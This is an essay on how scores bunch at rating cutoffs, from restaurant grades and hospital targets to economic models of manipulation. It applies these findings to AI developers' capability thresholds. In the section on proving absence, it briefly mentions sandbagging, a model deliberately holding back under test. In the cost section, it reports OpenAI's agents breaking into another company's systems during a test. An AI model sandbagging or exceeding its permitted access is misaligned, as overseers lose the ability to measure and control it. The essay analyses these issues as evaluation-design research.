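# Bunching at rating cutoffs and its lessons for AI capability thresholds

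## Cutoffs in public ratings and in AI safety frameworks

New York City health inspectors give restaurants points for violations, with more points for severe ones, and the city converts the total into a letter grade. A restaurant with 13 points gets an A, and one more point would put it in the B range. Public bodies similarly rate hospitals and schools by dividing a long scale into a few grades. Since 2023, several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have set related cutoffs for their own models, promising stronger safeguards if a model proves capable enough at something dangerous. Any such cutoff gives someone a reason to want the result on one side of it.

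### Thirteen points and fourteen

A score is the total number of points. A tier is a band of scores that the rater reports as one grade, star level or pass/fail result, and a cutoff is the score at which the rating changes from one tier to the next. *Impact of a Letter-Grade Program on Restaurant Sanitary Conditions and Diner Behavior* (Wong, McKelvey and colleagues, 2015) describes New York's restaurant grades, in which fewer points are better and two cutoffs separate three tiers: A for 0 to 13 points, B for 14 to 27, and C for 28 or more.

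Under the New York restaurant grading rules that Wong and colleagues describe, a restaurant that scores 13 points on its first, unannounced visit gets an A immediately, and its next round of inspection comes 11 to 13 months later. A restaurant that scores 14 gets a full reinspection at least seven days later and posts a grade based on that second score. Even if the second visit goes perfectly, the next round comes after only 5 to 7 months. Going from 12 points to 13 changes nothing. A jump in reward or penalty at a cutoff, like the one between 13 and 14, is called a notch. Customers make this notch larger by using the grades to choose restaurants. In a telephone survey 18 months into the program, 88% of the New Yorkers who had seen the grade cards said they considered them when deciding where to eat.

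A notch can cause bunching, where more scores fall just on the favourable side of a cutoff, and fewer just on the other side, than a smooth distribution would give. New York's inspection scores show some bunching. When Wong and colleagues smoothed the distribution, the share of first inspections in the A range fell from 30.7% to 27.4%.

A cluster of restaurants at 13 points does not show that anyone cheated, because a score can end up just past a cutoff in several ways. The owner of a restaurant that would have scored 16 may repair the hand-washing sink, which makes the kitchen cleaner and brings the score down to 13, and then see no point in spending more. Or an inspector who has counted 14 points may leave out a small violation, from kindness or to avoid an argument. That omission is manipulation, which means changing the reported score without changing the quality it should measure.

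The last cause of bunching is selection, in which the rules, or the people using them, affect which scores count. No kitchen changes, and nobody records anything false. Retakes are the simplest example. Suppose a restaurant's score varies by luck from one visit to the next and lands in the A range 40% of the time. If a second visit replaces any first visit that misses an A, the restaurant's chance of an A rises from 40% to 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), though the cooks do nothing differently. A New York restaurant can also appeal its result to an administrative tribunal, which can improve the score. Appeals matter more near the cutoff, because an owner with 14 points has more to gain from a small correction than an owner with 20. Choosing who takes the test has a similar effect, as when a school keeps its weakest pupils at home on exam day.

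In practice these causes mix. Wong and colleagues report that in July 2013, 46% of restaurants had scored in the A range on their latest initial inspection, and 45% of those that needed a reinspection then earned an A. These figures imply that roughly 70% finished the round with an A. Some of that gain came from a week or more of cleaning and some, presumably, from chance differences between inspections. The posted grades don't show how much each contributed.

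### Testing AI models for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give serious help with harms such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. The survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

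The tests range from automated question sets to months of expert work. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes questions on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. The company largely decides for itself whether to gather more evidence, which can come from experts who attack the model, studies in a working laboratory or tests by an outside organisation. All three companies run the evaluations themselves and bring in outsiders where they see fit, but Anthropic has lately gone further. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside testers whose access resembles an employee's.

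A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget or further training. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, with the best supporting software available, and still treats any single round's result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly warns that others may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than the company puts into assessing it.

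### The three companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July 8, has four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage, and the fourth covers automated research, for now only AI research. Most of the definitions are verbal, such as a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but the one for AI research includes a number. Anthropic will count that threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the pace that prevailed without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause, or if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost. For each threshold, the company lists its own plans and, separately,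 recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it makes its case for how dangerous its current models are and how well its safeguards work. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic sets no pass mark, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outside review is compulsory if the company concludes that a model has crossed the AI-research threshold and also redacts the report heavily, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, asks for one. The company also keeps the right to pause whenever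 it sees fit. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

OpenAI's framework is older, with Version 2 dating from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while issuing a separate document on legal requirements. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI comes closest of the three to a numerical cutoff, since its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that staff fix in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a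 level. But a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group weighs these scores with the other evidence, and it can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no protections. The new Tracked Capability Levels are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe. Together, the levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions). The company also uses early-warning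 thresholds, which it calls alert thresholds, that a model should reach before it reaches a Critical level. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the Critical level and plan a response. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include updating the alert threshold. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before an external release. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the Tracked levels but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

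### What a crossing costs, and which side is the good one

OpenAI's model Astra gives some idea of the size of the notch. On August 7, 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On paper that level is severe: OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, at a time when monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It had also paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. (The threshold was not the only reason. OpenAI's agents had recently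 broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI gives both events as grounds for slowing down.)

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Crossing the highest threshold therefore led to delay, extra computing and a narrower release, but not a ban. A company facing commercial competition still has good reason to avoid those consequences.

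A developer usually benefits when its model falls below a capability threshold, because it passes by showing that the model cannot do something. Google DeepMind, for example, deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment if a model reaches none of its capability levels. Lower scores are also better on New York's restaurant inspection scale, but a restaurant earns a low score by doing well under inspection, whereas a model gets one by doing badly on a test. Testers can easily produce a low score without recording anything false, by leaving out a useful tool, allowing too little computing time or stopping early.

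It is also easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. A model that builds a working attack has the ability, but if it fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not draw it out. The model might even have held back. OpenAI lists sandbagging, where a model performs differently under test than in real use, as a subject for research. Ruling out an ability also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI-research threshold then in force, but acknowledged in the same statement that ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

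### Features to compare

How far the experience of restaurants, hospitals and schools applies to AI depends on several factors. A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result that a city inspector normally lacks. Whoever sets the cutoff can also move it. The number of subjects limits what an outsider can detect. Among thousands of restaurants, an excess at 13 points stands out on a chart, but a few models a year are too few to form a distribution, so someone has to examine each judgement individually. A larger notch gives a stronger motive to land on the favourable side. People can aim precisely only at a cutoff they know beforehand, but a vague cutoff leaves more discretion to those who want a particular answer.

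| Feature | New York restaurants | The three AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores | City inspectors | The developer, with outside testers in some cases |
| Who sets the line | The city, through regulations open to public comment | The developer |
| How many subjects | About 24,000 at any time | A few new leading models a year |
| How large the notch is | A reinspection, a shorter wait until the next round, possibly a worse card in the window | New safeguards, possible delay, limits on release |
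| Whether the cutoff is known beforehand | Yes, to the point | The threshold in words, yes; the result that will decide, only partly or not at all |

It is unclear whether pass/fail judgements about dangerous AI abilities are distorted in the same way as restaurant inspection scores near the 14-point cutoff, so that models are rated just below a threshold more often than their real abilities warrant. If they are, it is also unclear which ways of setting the threshold would resist this distortion.

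## Economic models of why scores gather at a cutoff

A very simple model produces bunching. Suppose each subject, such as a school or a restaurant, has a natural score that it would get without special effort, and that higher scores are better. (On New York's restaurant scale, lower scores are better, but the reasoning is the same.) Reaching the cutoff is worth B, and points beyond it add nothing. Raising the score by x points costs c·x²/2, where c sets how expensive points are, so each extra point costs more than the last, as it would if subjects used the cheapest methods first.

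### Who moves, and how far

A subject that starts d points short of the cutoff should either stay where it is or move up by exactly d. A smaller move costs money without reaching the cutoff, and a larger one costs more for the same benefit. Moving is worthwhile if its cost, c·d²/2, is no more than the benefit, B, so every subject within √(2B/c) points below the cutoff moves up to it, and those further below stay where they are.

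Suppose the cutoff is 90, B = 8 and c = 1. The reach is then √16, or 4 points. Getting to 90 takes 0.5 units of effort from 89, 2 from 88, 4.5 from 87, and 8 from 86. Passing is worth 8, so a subject at 86 breaks even and is assumed to move. A subject at 85 would need 12.5, so it stays. If 100 subjects start at each whole-number score, 500 end up at 90 and none at 86, 87, 88 or 89, so a chart of the scores has a spike at the cutoff and a gap just below it.

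The reach grows with the square root of the prize, so quadrupling B doubles the reach to 8 points. The reach also doubles if points become easier to gain and c falls to a quarter of its value. If c is close to zero, nearly everyone on the scale can get to the cutoff.

Real improvement and manipulation would produce the same chart, so the model cannot show whether the 400 newcomers at 90 deserve that score. The calculations below assume the worst case, in which all of the movement is manipulation and natural scores measure true quality.

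The clean spike and the empty hole also depend on the strong assumptions that all subjects know their natural score and the cutoff, face the same B and c, and can hit 90 exactly. If c varies, some subjects at 88 will stay there while others move up from 83 to 90, which makes the hole shallower and wider. Subjects that would not cheat for any benefit fill it in further. If the score depends partly on luck, cautious subjects aim a little above 90, so the spike spreads into a hump above the cutoff.

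### Smooth rewards and random cutoffs

If there is no cutoff and every point is worth the same amount b, a subject that moves up by x gains b·x − c·x²/2, which is largest when x = b/c. This distance doesn't depend on the starting score, so every subject moves up by the same amount. If the rater spreads the prize of 8 evenly over the 20 points from 80 to 100, each point is worth 0.4 and each subject in that range adds 0.4 points. Apart from small effects at the two ends, the distribution shifts up slightly and keeps its shape, with no spike. The subjects stay in the same order, and a rater who knows b and c can subtract the 0.4 to recover the natural scores.

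A rater who must give a pass or fail can get a similar effect by drawing the cutoff at random. Suppose any value from 80 to 100 is equally likely, and nobody learns the draw until the scores are final. Within that range, each extra point raises the chance of passing by 1/20, so it is worth B/20, or 0.4, the same as under the smooth reward. Each subject therefore moves up by B/(20c) = 0.4 points.

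The table compares this with the known cutoff, treating scores as continuous, with 100 subjects per point.

| | Known cutoff of 90 | Cutoff drawn from 80 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| How far a subject moves | Up to 4 points | 0.4 points |
| Total points added | 800 | 800 |
| Total cost of the moves | About 1,070 | About 160 |
| Subjects who pass although their natural score is below the cutoff in force | 400 | About 40 |
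| Subjects whose result is wrong if the true standard is 90 | 400 | About 500 |

Total manipulation is the same under both cutoffs. With the known cutoff, 400 subjects move by 2 points on average, and with the random one, about 2,000 move by 0.4. But manipulation changes a result only if it moves a subject across the cutoff, and a shift of 0.4 rarely does. The random cutoff therefore lets about a tenth as many subjects pass wrongly, judged by whichever cutoff is drawn.

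If 90 is the score that really separates good subjects from bad ones, a randomly drawn cutoff of 97 fails many good subjects, and one of 83 passes many bad ones. Averaged over all the draws, these errors outnumber the ones that manipulation caused, as the last row of the table shows. Narrowing the range to 86 to 94 reduces the number of subjects who get the wrong result to about 210. Random cutoffs therefore suit cases where the exact cutoff was already somewhat arbitrary.

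Subjects near the ends of the range behave slightly differently from those in the middle. Those just under 100 stop at 100 because no draw can be higher, which creates a small cluster of about 40 subjects. Among subjects below 80, only those above 79.8 find it worthwhile to move into the range. These two effects on the total shift cancel out.

Total manipulation stays the same only if scores are evenly spread and the cost of moving a score rises with the square of the distance moved. If many more subjects score in the low 80s than near 90, a random cutoff gives those in the low 80s a reason to manipulate their scores that a known cutoff of 90 would not. The calculation also assumes that a subject values a 5% chance of the prize 5% as much as the prize itself.

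However, a small fixed cost of cheating makes the random cutoff much more effective. A subject's net gain from adding 0.4 points there is only 0.08, or 1% of the prize. If the fixed cost is higher than that, perhaps because cheating takes an accomplice or risks exposure, no subject in the model cheats. The same cost would hardly change behaviour at a known cutoff, where a subject at 89 stands to gain 7.5. Restricting scores to whole points also prevents cheating under the random cutoff, because the first point costs 0.5 and brings in only 0.4.

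### Why raters use tiers at all

A reward that rises smoothly with the score avoids the spike at a cutoff, and publishing exact scores tells the public more than publishing tiers. Economists have still offered several reasons for using tiers, two of which concern the behaviour of the people being graded.

One explanation is effort. In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) study students who choose how hard to work, get a score that depends partly on chance, and care mainly about their rank in the class. Such students often work harder for a grade of A, B or C than for an exact score. For example, a strong student might get 80 by coasting and 90 by working, while a weak student gets 60 by coasting and 70 by working. With exact scores, the strong student comes first whatever either of them does, so neither has a reason to work. If a B covers scores from 65 to 84, the weak student can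 tie with a strong student who coasts by working, and the strong student can prevent that by working for an A.

When students differ in ability, the best scheme in *Grading exams* also gives fewer A's than there are top students, so that even they must compete. The paper shows that fixed cutoffs are better than grading on a curve when students' scores are independent of one another.

This argument probably doesn't apply well to dangerous-capability evaluations, because it assumes that the subjects want to rank high, and a developer usually gains from a low score. If tiers make a developer work harder at all, it may be to stay in the lower tier.

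The other reason is that coarse grades can encourage more firms to seek certification. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) models a firm that knows its product's quality and decides whether to apply for certification, which takes time and trouble. The certifier measures quality perfectly and wants only to inform the public. Buyers judge a certified firm by its grade and an uncertified one by the average quality of all uncertified firms. A mediocre firm may decide that an exact score isn't worth the trouble, since buyers would see that it is mediocre. A plain "pass" groups the firm with better ones, which makes applying more attractive.

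In one of Harbaugh and Rasmusen's examples, firms' quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1. If applying for certification costs 0.4 on the same scale, exact grading attracts only the top fifth of firms, those with quality of 0.8 or more. A pass mark at 0.5 attracts the whole top half. Buyers then learn less about each certified firm, but the average squared error of their estimates across all firms falls from 0.043 to 0.021. An "honours" scheme, which gives a pass from 0.4 to 0.8 and exact scores above that, halves the error again. Exact grading does beat pass/fail when applying costs little, but Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, under their assumptions, the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honours.

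The argument works only if firms can choose not to be graded, and real labels fit that pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, and only five of these had exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels had fine or exact grades. New York's restaurant inspections are mandatory, so the need to encourage participation cannot justify the letter grades there.

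AI developers more closely resemble the voluntary case, since much of the testing for dangerous capabilities rests on their own policies, and a developer might agree to publish a pass but not a score. However, *Coarse Grades* assumes that quality is a fixed number the certifier measures perfectly, which is a poor description of AI testing because an AI model's measured ability depends on elicitation. A coarse grade therefore hides both how well the AI model did and how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities.

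### Designing a test that people will try to cheat

A rater who needs a known cutoff can still choose where to put it. In the invented example, where subjects can raise their scores by up to 4 points, suppose the true standard is 90 and the rater sets the cutoff at 94. Every subject with a natural score from 90 to 94 finds it worthwhile to move up to 94, and no subject below 90 does. Only subjects who meet the true standard pass, and all of them do, although many cheat to reach the cutoff.

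Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) generalize this idea in *Test Design under Falsification*. In their model, an agent who always wants approval can secretly falsify what goes into a test, at a cost that rises with the size of the falsification. Their main example is a carmaker that fits a device to lower its vehicles' emissions during official testing. The designer commits to a test in advance, on behalf of a receiver who wants to approve only the cases that meet the true standard. The best test sets the pass mark above that standard and relies on compliant agents to falsify their inputs to reach it. They call this productive falsification and prove that an optimal test must induce it.

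Achieving this accuracy leaves the honest subjects worse off. In the example, a subject at 90 uses up the full value of its pass proving something that was already true. In one of the paper's numerical cases, falsification can take away more than half of what the agent would have gained from a test that nobody could falsify.

How well the method works depends on how hard it is to falsify a score. If B were 72 in the invented example, subjects could raise their scores by up to 12 points, and the cutoff would have to be 102, above the top of a 100-point scale. For cases like this, Perez-Richet and Skreta set the pass mark as high as possible and give some substandard subjects a chance of approval, so that they have no reason to cheat. If the burden of faking a top score equals 0.7 of the value of an approval, the test approves such a subject 30% of the time when it is honest. Cheating would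 net the subject the same 0.3. When falsification is easier still, the test must also turn away some good subjects at random. When falsification takes no effort, no test of this kind is informative, and the receiver has to decide by the average quality of all applicants.

(Their general theorem does not cover the cost formula used above. It assumes that one large lie costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it, whereas under the formula a move of 4 points costs 8 and two moves of 2 points cost 4 in total. The cutoff of 94 works anyway, as direct calculation shows.)

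A designer who raises the cutoff also needs to know the reach. If passing were worth 18 instead of 8, the reach would be 6, and a cutoff of 94 would let in everyone down to 88. If passing were worth only 2, subjects between 90 and 92 would fail despite meeting the standard. A designer who uses a random cutoff doesn't need to know the reach, which partly makes up for the errors of that method.

The assumption that falsification is costly is doubtful for AI developers, because a developer can get the low score it wants by testing less thoroughly, which saves money. The remaining deterrents are mostly the risk of exposure and the developer's own wish to know what its model can do. If these are weak, AI testing is close to the case where nothing deters falsification and a pass carries almost no information.

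The receiver does considerably better when falsification is detectable. Perez-Richet and Skreta also study a receiver who can see how much the agent falsifies but cannot commit in advance to rejecting every cheat. The designer adds a middle grade that mixes just enough good subjects with bad ones for the receiver to be willing to approve it. Any falsification adds bad subjects to that grade, and the receiver stops approving it. The agent therefore loses some approvals by cheating, even if falsification itself is free. In a version with two levels of quality, where agents can falsify only upwards, the best such test preserves at least half of the value the receiver would get from full information. It needs a continuous range of favourable grades to do so, which is an argument against pass/fail tests whenever an outsider can observe how the testing went.

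A designer can also make the reward depend less on the score. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) starts from the smooth reward, where everyone raises their score by b/c, but lets some subjects game the score more easily than others. If everyone could game equally well, the rater would subtract the common shift and lose no information. When abilities differ, the rater cannot tell whether a 92 belongs to an honest subject or to a skilled manipulator whose natural score is 89. Making the reward depend more on the score widens the gap between how much skilled manipulators inflate their scores and how much everyone else does.

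Suppose the rater first collects data when nothing depends on the scores, finds them perfectly accurate, and gives them a weight of 1. People then begin to game them. The rater re-estimates the relationship from the new data and lowers the weight, which reduces the gaming, and repeats this until the weight settles. In one numerical example from Frankel and Kartik, it settles at 0.68, but the best weight is 0.59. Their formula gives an average squared error of 0.32 at the settled weight and 0.29 at the best one, on a scale where ignoring the scores gives 1. The original weight of 1 also gives an error of at least 1, so a rater who overlooks gaming does no better than one who ignores the scores.

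A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data as they stand, so a slightly lower weight uses them almost as well. But even a small cut in the weight reduces gaming, which improves the data by enough to outweigh that small loss.

Frankel and Kartik prove the result only for rewards that rise linearly with the score. A notch is far from linear, but their reasoning suggests that a rater should at least weigh a score near the cutoff together with evidence that is harder to game.

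It is hard for the rater to commit to the lower weight because it will later have reason to raise it. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data are less distorted by gaming, and the rater would do better to use 0.74. If people expect it to switch, they game more and the benefit disappears. An AI developer that writes its own framework and judges its own results is badly placed to make such a commitment, because it can reconsider how much a test should count after seeing the result. Competition makes this harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank that gave credit scores less weight than its rivals would only put itself at a disadvantage, and they suggest that government might have to step in.

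Keeping the scoring rule secret is an old idea. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus the examiners would test, so that they would study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when such secrecy is a good idea. In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier for them. If the employer announces equal pay rates, the worker does the easier task and neglects the other. Paying more for the harder task would solve this, but the employer does not know which task that is. Offering a choice of contracts does not help either, because workers pick the contract that pays best for the task they already prefer. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear pay schemes can get both kinds of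 worker to put effort into both tasks.

The employer can do better by announcing two pay schemes, one favouring each task, and committing to choose between them at random after the worker has acted. A worker who dislikes risk then divides their effort more evenly, as insurance against an unfavourable draw. Uncertainty here changes which tasks people work on, whereas in the earlier calculation a random cutoff made manipulation less effective without changing the total.

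Secrecy also costs the employer more, because workers want higher pay for bearing the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues show that an open scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough to hedge, or if the employer cares little about balance between the tasks. Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk.

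An outside body that tests AI models could use this method by drawing its test questions or cutoffs from a large pool. A developer that did not know which abilities would count would find it harder to hold back only on those. A developer that tests its own models chooses the tests, sees the scores as they come in and decides when to stop, so a hidden rule or random cutoff would constrain it only if someone else made the draw.

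## Score distributions and tests for false reporting

If people respond to a known cutoff as these models assume, real scores should cluster on its favourable side and leave a gap on the other. Charts of restaurant inspections, hospital waits and ambulance calls often show this pattern. But honest effort, retakes and simple arithmetic can produce a similar one, so researchers need more evidence than a chart to tell whether anyone falsified a score.

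### Measuring bunching

To measure bunching, an analyst estimates how many subjects would have received each score if the cutoff had not mattered. The usual method is to fit a smooth curve to the counts at scores away from the cutoff and extend it through the scores near the cutoff. The analyst then compares the actual counts near the cutoff with the curve.

Suppose again that higher scores are better and the cutoff is 90. Away from the cutoff, the number of subjects at each score rises by 10 per point, from 160 at 84 to 180 at 86, and from 240 at 92 to 260 at 94. A straight line fits these counts exactly and gives the expected counts between 86 and 92.

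| Score | Expected count | Actual count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 190 | 170 | −20 |
| 88 | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| 89 | 210 | 90 | −120 |
| 90 | 220 | 400 | +180 |
| 91 | 230 | 240 | +10 |

Scores of 87 to 89, just below the cutoff, have 190 fewer subjects than expected, and the cutoff and the score just above it have 190 more. If these are the same subjects, 32% of the 600 expected from 87 to 89 moved across the cutoff. The share is 11% at 87, 25% at 88 and 57% at 89, as one would expect if larger moves are harder to make.

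Economists often divide the excess by the expected count at the cutoff, which here gives 190/220, or 0.86. In the simple model, where everyone within reach moves up, this ratio equals the reach, so 400 newcomers at 100 subjects per point give a reach of 4 points. In the table, the gap extends 3 points down, but the ratio is below 1 because most subjects in that range stayed where they were.

The estimate of bunching depends partly on which scores the analyst chooses to leave out and how flexible a curve they fit. If the excluded range is too narrow, a flexible curve will follow the spike and hide some of it. The shortage below the cutoff may not match the excess above it. A much larger excess suggests that subjects came from further down the scale or that new ones joined, while a larger shortage suggests that some dropped out of the data.

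This analysis is unreliable when the counts are small. A count of about 210 typically varies by chance by about its square root, or 14, so a shortage of 120 is too large to be due to chance. With a hundredth as many subjects, the analyst would expect two at 89 and find one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Clusters at real cutoffs

New York's restaurant inspection scores, where lower is better, cluster clearly at 13, the last score that earns an A. Wellington (2014), in *Think NYC Restaurant Grading is Flawed?*, drew a smooth curve through the scores and judged that about 7,200 inspections should fall at each score from 12 to 16. Scores of 14, 15 and 16 should then total 21,600 inspections, but there were only 13,029, or 40% fewer. Inspectors gave 13 points about three times as often as 14.

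The threefold difference between neighbouring scores applies only to restaurants close to the cutoff, and the smoothing by Wong and colleagues removed only about one in nine A grades.

In Los Angeles County, inspectors subtract points from 100, and a restaurant needs 90 for an A. In *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, Makofske (2017) examined 140,163 inspections from October 2014 to September 2016, all of which found at least one violation. Scores of 89 were rarer than scores of 86. The count jumped at 90, the most common score, and dropped again at 91. A smaller jump appeared at 80, where the B range begins.

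Hospital waiting times show similar clusters. Under a policy that took effect in 2004, England's emergency departments had to deal with 98% of patients within four hours. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that Locker and Mason found a spike around the four-hour limit in the lengths of stay of patients who were admitted to a hospital ward.

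In 2009 New Zealand adopted a similar target, that 95% of patients should leave the emergency department within six hours. Tenbensel and colleagues studied four hospitals that handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits. For patients admitted to a ward, they measured the spike at the limit as the percentage who left in the last 15 minutes before it, minus the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. In 2009 only one hospital had a spike, which was small, and it had set its own six-hour target a year earlier. By 2012 three hospitals had spikes of around 4 percentage points and the fourth had a spike of over 8.

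This formula is useful for comparing hospitals, but it overstates how many patients moved. If 4% of patients would naturally leave in each quarter of an hour, and staff shift 2% of all patients from just after the limit to just before it, the shares become 4%, 6% and 2%. The formula then gives 6 − (4 + 2)/2, or 3 points instead of 2, because the shift has also lowered one of the two shares used for comparison. Fitting a curve to data further from the limit avoids this problem.

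The pressure on English managers was stronger. From 2001 the government rated hospitals from zero to three stars each year, and in 2002 it extended the ratings to ambulance services. Newspapers published the results. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that twelve hospitals got no stars in the first year and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the system as targets combined with "an element of terror".

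For ambulance services, the main target was to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes. A service that reached fewer than 65% got no stars. England had only 31 ambulance services, too few for a useful chart of their overall results, but each one recorded the time of every response. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health regulator, charted those times and found that staff in about a third of the services had "corrected" some of them by hand. In an honest service, the number of responses fell unevenly as response times got longer, with no jump at 8 minutes. The charts for other services had a step there, and one had a tall spike.

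Where the regulator saw a clear break, it fitted a line to the counts between 7 and 8 minutes and extended it to predict the number of calls between 8 and 9 minutes. In most cases that it judged significant, the recorded number fell outside the range expected by chance. The method probably exaggerates the gap, since the line is fitted to the same minute in which corrected times would fall. But the regulator estimated that corrections improved a service's performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement did not come from altered response times.

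There is little evidence of this kind for the star ratings that the US government gives to hospitals and to Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to its main health insurance for older people. It is unclear whether the scores behind those stars bunch at the cutoffs.

### Clusters without cheating

Retakes can produce a large jump at a cutoff even if every score is honest. Take the earlier example, in which luck puts 40% of a restaurant's visits in the A range. Suppose 100 first visits end at each score, every restaurant that misses an A gets a second visit, and the data keep only its last result. The 60% of restaurants that get a second visit add 60 results at every score. Each A-range score then has 160 results, while each worse score has only 60 because the data drop the first results there. The ratio at the cutoff is 2.7 to 1, nearly as large as New York's.

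Retakes, however, increase the number of restaurants at every A score by the same proportion, whereas New York's extra restaurants are at 12 and 13, beside the cutoff. Wellington also left out inspections less than 30 days after the previous one, which removes most of the quick second visits. Retakes therefore explain little of the spike, although the size of the estimated shortage depends on the assumption that scores from 12 to 16 would otherwise be equally common.

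When people record times by hand, rounding can create spikes that look like false reporting. One English ambulance service's response times spiked at the 8-minute target, but also at all the other whole minutes. Staff had entered many of the times to the nearest minute, and Bevan and Hamblin attribute the pattern to poor recording rather than to the target.

Tenbensel and colleagues examined the final digits of recorded lengths of stay in New Zealand's emergency departments. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about a tenth should have exactly 360, the longest stay that met the target. At one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011. Staff rounding to the nearest ten minutes would cause the same excess, but the timing is evidence against that explanation. At three of the hospitals the excess appeared only after the national target began, and at the fourth it began around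 the time of the hospital's own earlier target. Checking for a similar excess at 300 and 420 minutes, where no target applied, would make the test stronger.

A scoring rule can make some totals more likely than others and some impossible. Las Vegas inspectors give 5 demerits for a critical violation and 3 for a major one, and since 2013 they have given none for minor ones. An A allows up to 10 demerits. A score of 7 is impossible because no combination of fives and threes adds up to it. A restaurant reaches 10 with two violations, but needs three for 11 and four for 12. If kitchens with two violations outnumber those with three, 10 will be more common than 11 even if inspectors are perfectly strict. An analyst who fitted a smooth curve across these scores could easily mistake this difference for bunching at the A cutoff.

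One remedy is to replace the fitted curve with the actual distribution from a period or place where scores were calculated the same way but there was no cutoff.

### Los Angeles: 2 points or 4

Makofske looked for a decision that only the inspector makes, to distinguish false reporting from owners cleaning just enough to get an A.

Most violations in Los Angeles carry a fixed deduction of 1, 2 or 4 points. For eleven others, the inspector deducts either 2 or 4 points, depending on how serious the violation is. The county defines the two levels of seriousness, for example by food temperature, so in principle the inspector has little to decide.

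Suppose one restaurant has lost 7 points on other violations and also has one of these. It gets 91 and an A if the inspector deducts 2 points, or 89 and a B if the inspector deducts 4. A second restaurant with the same violation has lost only 4 points elsewhere, so it gets 94 or 92, which is an A either way. The second restaurant is cleaner, so if anything it should get the 2-point deduction more often.

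Makofske found the opposite. Inspectors chose the 2-point deduction about 74% of the time when the choice could affect the grade and about 57% of the time when it could not. This is an increase of 29%, even though the restaurants whose grade could not be affected had better hygiene. When Makofske compared visits to the same 10,590 restaurants, the increase was about 40%.

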